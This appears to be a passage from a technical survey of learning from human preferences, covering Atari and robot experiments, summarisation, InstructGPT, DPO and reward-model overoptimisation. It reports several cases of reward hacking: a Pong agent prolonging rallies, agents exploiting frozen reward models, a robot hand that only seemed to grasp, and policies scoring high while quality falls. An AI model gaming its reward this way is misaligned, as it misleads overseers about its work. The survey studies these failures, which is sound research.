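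The best-known result is a behaviour with no built-in reward. The simulated robot Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. They used the same method of comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic. They gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

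People saw very little of what the agents did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million that the agent played. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about 36 dollars, for five hours' work at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about 25 dollars. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That holds for arcade games, which anyone can judge after five minutes' practice, but much less for text that experts have to judge.

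### Why the questions have to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, with the oracle giving the answers. The most informative test collected all the comparisons at the start, from an agent that had not learned anything yet. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same strokes.

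The oracle had answered every question correctly, so the problem was the clips it was asked about. An untrained Pong player misses almost every ball and hardly ever wins a point, so a reward model trained on its clips can learn that missing is bad but very little about scoring. Suppose it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for a won one. An attacking shot that wins the point nine times out of ten is worth +0.8 in the real game, but the reward model values it at −0.1. Returning the ball safely for ever is worth 0, so the agent does that. If the questions continue during training, the clips will include these long rallies and some points the agent happens to win, and the reward model will learn from the answers that scoring is better than prolonging the rally.

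A reward model learned over the whole of one agent's training can still fail when used to train another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though they had a good reward model from the first step. In three games they did much worse, and the real score collapsed while the predicted reward rose. A new agent presumably takes a different path through the game and finds loopholes that the raters never saw in the first agent's play.

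When raters kept comparing clips during training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score dip while the predicted reward rose, but the exploitation didn't last. Once an agent uses a loophole often, the loophole appears in the clips and the rater can mark it down. This protection fails when the rater doesn't recognise the problem, as sometimes happens. In one case, a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

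The other ablations supported asking raters to compare clips. On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned to predict each clip's exact total reward, probably because the totals vary so widely. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The reward model also learned more from clips than from single frames, and raters compared short clips nearly as fast as still images.

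### Getting more from each comparison

A comparison carries at most about one bit of information, and a person can supply only a few hundred bits an hour. The first comparisons are often wasted, because an agent that moves at random does little worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started from recordings of an expert player. Their agent first imitated the recordings and then trained on a reward model, as in the 2017 method, while keeping the expert's play in its memory. In some runs, the program also paired clips of the early agent with clips of the expert and recorded the expert as the winner, which added labels without any work from a person.

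They tested the combination of recorded play and comparisons on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons each. It beat pure imitation on seven games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons, and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are far apart, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The recordings' usefulness is limited by the player's skill. In Breakout, labelling the expert's clips as better made the agent worse, because the expert didn't use the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel and bounce the ball behind the wall.

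Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, managed without an expert. Before anyone answers a question, their agent spends 10,000 steps exploring for a reward that depends only on novelty:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s_k\rVert$$

Here s_k is the k-th nearest of the states the agent has already visited, so the agent gets more reward for reaching states unlike earlier ones. The first clips people see then show a range of movements instead of twitching.

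The second change is to reuse old experience. PEBBLE's learning algorithm stores everything the agent has done and keeps training on it, so the agent needs far less new experience. Stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, which is why Christiano and colleagues had avoided such algorithms. PEBBLE recomputes all the stored rewards each time the reward model is updated. On a walking task for a four-legged robot, recomputing them improved results considerably, and the initial exploration improved results further.

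With 1,400 oracle answers, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward baseline, although it received at least as many answers. The PEBBLE authors also acted as human trainers and taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons, while the 2017 paper used 900. Nobody measured the two sets of flips on a common scale, so the difference is only a rough sign of how much the method had improved.

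Selecting which clips to compare, rather than picking them at random, has helped less than expected. In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement among reward models did worse than random selection on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it slowed training without improving results. In PEBBLE it helped on the four-legged robot but not on simpler ones. *B-Pref*, a benchmark with scripted teachers, confirmed the gain on the four-legged robot. There, Lee and colleagues found that uncertain pairs taught the reward model more, even though the teacher judged more of them to be ties.

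### Programs in the teacher's place

Much of this evidence comes from oracles, which are programs that label comparisons using the task's reward function. Their labels are instant and free, so researchers can repeat an experiment ten times. They can also measure the agent against the same reward that produced the labels. Ibarz and colleagues used an oracle for most of their runs, and all of PEBBLE's benchmark scores depend on one.

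But an oracle is also a stand-in for a human, and an unusually convenient one. It adds up the rewards exactly as the reward model assumes a person would, and it can detect things that nobody could see in a clip. Because people can't see the turning forces in a robot's joints, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large ones from the true reward. An oracle also can't correct a badly written reward. Lee and colleagues found that an agent could earn the maximum score on a standard walking task while using only one leg, so an oracle using that reward would have no basis for preferring a two-legged walk. They taught the agent to walk on both legs with 200 human comparisons.

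Ibarz and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and oracles after 2017, using contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the contractors' feedback did better than agents trained on the oracle's only on Beamrider. They did about as well on most games and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Some of the gap reflects a difference in goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked the agent down for dying, but the game's score does not penalize it.

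Raters also tried to help the agent by preferring clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The reward model then learned what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. A hint of this kind had helped on Ant, but there the researchers had devised it and put it in the instructions.

Lee and colleagues designed B-Pref's scripted teachers to be less perfect than the oracle, but on the four-legged robot, agents learned more from two of these teachers than from the oracle. One skips the comparison if neither clip shows good behaviour, and the other rates the clips equal if they are nearly so.

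B-Pref's teachers are still a limited test of how well a method will work with people. Each has a single flaw, at a strength the researchers chose. In some, the flaw is random error, which tends to cancel out over many comparisons. The raters who rewarded apparent exploration repeatedly erred in the same direction, and a reward model learns a consistent error as readily as the goal. B-Pref's short-sighted teacher also errs consistently, by giving too much weight to the end of each clip, but none of the teachers favours behaviour that the true reward ignores. A method could therefore do well with all of them and still fail with the raters who rewarded apparent exploration.

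### Asking for reasons, or stepping in

Some recent work tries to learn more from each person by recording why they preferred a clip. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, did this for a simulated racing car. They first built a simulator by training a network on recorded drives to predict what the car would see next. A person drove in it for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose, and then judged pairs of clips from those drives. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass, and, if both were, which was better.

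If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the better one gets 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the usual loss is lowest when the reward gap between the clips is 1.1, while with a label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows, so safety ends up with more weight than speed.

After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained without reasons. Giving reasons added only about four minutes to an hour of answering. The car also slowed down for bends and covered less of the track, which is acceptable in a city but not in a race. The reasons also made the method less sensitive to some errors. When Kazantzidis and colleagues scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, performance fell only a little. Wrong answers about unsafe clips reduced it far more, and the method broke down once more than 15% of them were wrong.

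People had to provide this feedback instead of an oracle, because the racing game's reward function doesn't apply to the scenes that the learned simulator generates. One person did the main labelling, and a second repeated part of it.

Reasons look less valuable in Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, where a simple restriction on the reward model did as much as asking people for reasons. They collected 350 human comparisons of a robot's paths around obstacles, each with tags such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and trained the reward model to predict the tags as well as the choice. The robot then learned from the sum of an ordinary task reward and the learned one. With the larger of the two weights tried for the learned reward, the robot reached its goal in 65% of runs without the tags and 68% with them.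 It succeeded in 82% of runs when the tags were replaced by a penalty on rewards that were large or jumped between steps, and in 73% when both were used. Three people who judged the paths without knowing which policy had made them liked the penalty-only version about as much as the one with both.

A person can also express a preference by taking the controls. In Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, a person supervises a simulated car as it learns to drive. Every second, the screen shows where the car would go if it kept repeating its current action. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The program then treats the person's action as preferred to the car's, both at that moment and at the next four predicted steps. It trains the policy directly on these comparisons, without a reward model, and also trains it to imitate the person's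 actions.

Extending the correction to future steps teaches the car about dangerous positions it never reached. But the further ahead a step is, the less likely the person would be to make the same correction there. Extending by four steps worked best in this simulator, and longer extensions eventually made the car drive worse.

After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its test drives. The best earlier method reached 46% and needed the person at the controls for 49% of the training, compared with 29% for the new method. Cai and colleagues repeated the training with a neural network in the person's place, and that car completed 81%. The results are close, but the network had practised driving for 20 million steps and followed a fixed rule, taking over whenever the predicted path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow, whereas a human supervisor has to notice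 the danger in time.

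## Stiennon et al. 2020: learning to summarise, and the step to chatbots

A rater can compare two clips of an Atari game in a few seconds, but to compare two summaries she has to read the original text first, and careful readers can still disagree about which is better. When researchers at OpenAI first tried the method on summaries in 2019, their raters rewarded behaviour the researchers didn't want. Stiennon and colleagues largely fixed this in 2020 by changing how they worked with raters, and OpenAI then used the same training steps to build a general assistant.

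### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had trained on web pages. Raters picked the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned from their choices. The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Training used 5,000 choices per style. Raters then preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages in the cheerful style and 86% in the descriptive one.

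The summarisation model, trained on 60,000 human choices, mostly copied from the text. It lifted whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they slightly preferred a program that returned the first three sentences to the model.

Copying makes summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each of the two datasets. They judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. That explains why the model copied, but not why raters liked copied sentences better than a person's own summary. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is a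 quick way to judge a summary.

When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The paper reports two different figures for agreement between a researcher and a rater, 38% and 46%. Because the system collected answers continuously during training, the reward model had often learned from a careless rater's answers before anyone identified the rater.

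### A closer relationship with raters

Stiennon and colleagues instead collected answers in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the answers. New raters received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. They were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by hurrying. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls.

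On a set of pairs that both groups judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The raters no longer seemed to be applying a different standard from the researchers, though the margins of error are too wide to show that they were more reliable. Across all the training data, the two groups agreed about 73% of the time.

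Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually asked only one rater about each pair of summaries, so that they could cover more pairs. Leaving out less confident answers made the reward model worse, and leaving out weaker raters didn't help.

The new raters gave low scores to Reddit summaries made of copied sentences. But on news, they still preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. So the 2019 raters may have had good reasons for some of their choices on news, but probably not on Reddit.

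### From 64,832 comparisons to a policy

Stiennon and colleagues first used imitation to train language models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The models learned to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. To reduce the effect of length on quality, the researchers kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words).

In the second stage, raters compared summaries written by the Reddit users, the imitation models and successive trained policies. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons and the last from all 64,832. The researchers started each reward model as a copy of an imitation model, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single score, and trained it on the Bradley-Terry loss. They then shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero.

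The third stage was reinforcement learning. The policy began as the imitation model and wrote summaries one token at a time, and the reward model scored each summary only at the end. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. The policy wrote a million summaries during training, or about fifteen for every human comparison. This stage needed only the posts, not human-written summaries.

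### The KL penalty

A policy that only chases the reward model's score can drift into strange text that no rater ever saw. Stiennon and colleagues, like Ziegler's group, therefore charged the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, here the imitation model. The distance measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a post x and possible summaries y, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

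The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible texts, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that gives each text a probability of 0.5 has a divergence from the reference of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51.

The full reward for a summary is the reward model's score r minus the penalty:

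$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is β times the divergence. (This β sets the strength of the penalty and is not the β that measured how reliably a person chooses.) Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended at a divergence of 14, so the average penalty was 0.7 points of reward. At that divergence, a typical summary was about a million times as probable under the trained policy as under the imitation model. A summary had about 40 tokens, so the factor per token was only about 1.4.

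The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from always writing the same thing. In the 2019 style tasks, where raters judged only the style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

We can work out exactly which policy is best under this reward. For a single post, leaving out x, define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

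where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

If we put this into the full reward, the reference policy cancels, and the average reward of any policy π becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

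The same two texts have reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If their rewards are 0 and 1, then at a β of 0.5 the second text's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the first, so the best policy produces the second text 45% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the second text's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, and the best policy produces it over 99.9% of the time.

At the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, one more point of reward multiplies a text's odds by almost 500 million. An error of half a point in the reward model would multiply them by 22,000, which helps explain why summaries get worse if training optimises the reward too strongly. Real training usually doesn't reach the best policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible result for a given divergence, and their policy was still well below it after two million texts.

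A bug in the 2019 project showed the effect of the penalty. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while being trained to produce the text raters would like least. Because the researchers had told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only when training had finished.

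### How good the summaries were

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For an imitation model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than both.

Some of this was due to length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts which of two summaries wins, based on the policies that wrote them and the ratio of their lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the policies' results by about five percentage points and left the larger policy at about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over an imitation model of the same size.

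The comparison with imitation isn't quite even, because the human feedback took thousands of hours of extra work, while the imitation models learned from what Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have raters spend the same hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters' time is better spent giving feedback or writing summaries.

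The policies also summarised news articles well, although they had trained only on Reddit posts, most of them about relationships. Raters gave the larger policy's news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. An imitation model trained on the same Reddit posts got 4.41, and one trained on news summaries got 5.40. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 300 for the model trained on news.

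The reward model also generalised to news summaries. The larger version agreed with raters on 66.5% of pairs, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). It also detected small differences in meaning. When people made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher about 83% of the time, and other people preferred that version about 84% of the time. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time.

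The reward models' clearest weakness was a bias towards longer summaries. When an improvement made a summary shorter, people still preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward models scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher if someone added "What should I do?" at the end. Many of its training posts came from advice forums, so it had probably learned to favour summaries that end with a question.

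Even so, the reward model predicted raters' preferences better than ROUGE did. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the trained policy, it agreed with them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model agreed with them 62% of the time.

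### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same three stages to almost anything people ask a language model to do. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The resulting models are known as InstructGPT.

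To get more comparisons from each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are far from independent, since each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Processing each prompt's pairs together solved this.

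Even with the KL penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting text from its original training data. This recovered most of the lost performance without making raters like the answers less.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included information that wasn't in the text, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

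All of this measures what a small group of contractors liked. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as strongly. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of unfamiliar raters with 69.6%. But none of these raters had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

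### Removing the separate reward model

The three stages are awkward to run because the last one needs several large networks in memory and the policy has to keep generating new text to be scored. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that one can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Their method, usually shortened to DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy. Rearranged as above, it gives the reward of any reply in terms of the policy that is best for that reward:

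$$r(x,y)=s(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad s(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both replies answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. With y_w for the reply the rater chose and y_l for the other, the difference is

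$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)$$

We can check this with the two-text example. With β at 0.5, the best policy raised the probability of the second text from 10% to 45%, a factor of 4.51, and lowered that of the first from 90% to 55%, a factor of 0.61. The logarithms of these factors are 1.51 and −0.49, which differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by β gives 1, the gap in reward we started with.

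DPO puts the policy it is training in place of π\* and adjusts it until the formula predicts the raters' choices. With s_θ for the value of s under the policy in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the usual reward-model loss, with s_θ as the score. Each step makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

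DPO keeps all the assumptions behind a reward model, including that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The main practical difference is that DPO learns only from replies already in the dataset, while PPO also trains the policy on scores for new replies it generates.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the comparisons that Stiennon's raters had made, using a model with six billion parameters. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged DPO's summaries better than the Reddit users' own about 61% of the time, and a PPO policy's summaries better 57% of the time. (The match with Stiennon's 61% is a coincidence, since both the model and the judge were different.) When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, DPO's summaries beat the references 36% of the time,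 and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy, so a gap between their results partly reflects how well each was run. In a test where the true reward was known, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. PPO was evidently not optimising its objective fully. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a publicly available chat model that others had trained with PPO, but could not get it to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a raw language model with no training on preferences. DPO's simplicity is an advantage here, but these results don't show that it would beat a well-tuned PPO system on a much larger model.

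### Human preferences beside checked answers

By 2026, human preferences had become one source of reward among several. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes how training methods changed. InstructGPT's three stages were the standard in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, developers added more stages, including reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning central to the process. For several 2026 models, developers trained separate specialist models, then combined their skills in one model. Lambert still lists preference training as one of the three main methods, alongside imitation and verifiable rewards.

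A program that can check answers has clear advantages over a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, points out that a program gives the same score every time with almost no computation, and that a policy can exploit flaws in a learned reward model more easily. It advises making tasks checkable whenever possible. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on code, but it usually can't determine whether an open-ended answer is helpful, so developers still use learned rewards for that.

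The open model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) follows this division. Each prompt with a checkable answer comes with its own verifier. For other prompts, a language model acts as the reward model and compares the policy's reply with a fixed reference reply. The reward model learned from pairs of replies, with a loss much like the one Stiennon and colleagues used. During that training, a second model penalises it for picking the right reply for bad reasons.

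Some tasks call for rewarding both correctness and human preference, but adding the two rewards can place a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a preference score adds up to two. A wrong answer with a preference score of 1.8 then beats a correct one with 0.5, which totals 1.5. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, avoid this by ranking answers first by correctness and using preference only to order answers that are equally correct. The preferences come from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an argument. Developers generally train such models on human preference data. In their experiments, this ranking consistently did better than standard methods.

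The share of preference data that still comes from people is harder to estimate. Lambert cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The number of human comparisons need not have grown similarly, because a program can check millions of answers without any. A preference stage may not use human raters either. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift from human-annotated data towards feedback written by AI models, and Lambert reports that current training relies heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check.

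## What happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model

A reward model is most accurate on text similar to what raters compared. As training changes what the policy writes, those comparisons cover less of its output. Eventually the true quality of the output falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

### Stiennon's test

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy before its summaries got worse. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. Policies that moved only slightly away from the imitation model wrote better summaries than it did. With weaker penalties the summaries got worse, although the reward model predicted that raters would like them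 more. Eventually, its scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences. One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250, while the larger final policy stopped at 14.

The team ran a similar test on ROUGE, the automatic measure of word overlap, using a simpler method called *best-of-n sampling*, in which the imitation model writes n summaries of a post and the one with the highest score is kept. As n grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by any of the reward models, and at a much lower quality. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore withstand more optimisation than ROUGE, but still only a limited amount.

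A more accurate reward model helps, but accuracy improves slowly with more data or a larger model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. At 1.1% per doubling, a gain of 5% would take more than twenty times as many comparisons.

### Why score and quality separate

Part of the problem would exist even if the reward model's errors were random. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Answers that score 2 then have an average quality of 1, because a high score is as likely to come from a lucky error as from real quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for such errors:

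$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This kind of selection makes the score overestimate quality, but it never makes the answers worse. Answers that score 4 still have an average quality of 2, which is higher than 1.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy producing outputs unlike those that raters labelled. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. A policy can then write answers far longer than any that a rater saw, and their scores keep rising after the extra length has stopped helping. The same problem caused the Pong agent's endless rallies.

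High average accuracy gives little protection against over-optimisation. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step that an agent learns to visit repeatedly. They train the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real one. In their control tasks, this cut prediction errors in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They suggest the same approach for reward models, but these experiments were on simulators.

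### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes far more judgements than Stiennon's team could collect. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a *gold* reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

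They express distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

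Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{peak}}=b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

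and the gain is gone at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

With made-up values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.48, at a divergence of 55. It falls to 0.76 at a divergence of 250, and at about 400 the policy is no better than before training. For best-of-n, with made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25, at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the score only to 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers. With values like these, a developer would run out of computing power long before best-of-n did serious harm, whereas reinforcement learning can do serious harm just by running longer.

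Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted the rest of the data well.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model's flaws sooner.

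Methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, don't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits their results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answer better than the one in the dataset. Adding a correction for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

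The gold model is the main weakness of the 2022 study. It is a reward model from the same family as those being tested, so they may share flaws, and a policy that exploits a shared flaw appears to improve. Its labels also contained no noise. Most importantly, the study does not account for the difference between what raters choose and what they want, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. With real people, the decline could begin earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not.

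### When a KL penalty protects

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

Theory explains when stopping early is enough. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. Write q for the text's true quality and t for 1/β, so that t grows as the penalty weakens. For any one prompt, differentiating the average quality of this best policy π_t gives

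$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,q)$$

Weakening the penalty therefore improves the answers as long as score and quality are positively correlated in the text the policy currently writes. Once that correlation turns negative, as it did in Stiennon's test, weakening the penalty further makes the answers worse. A test on the reference policy's text measures the correlation only before optimisation begins.

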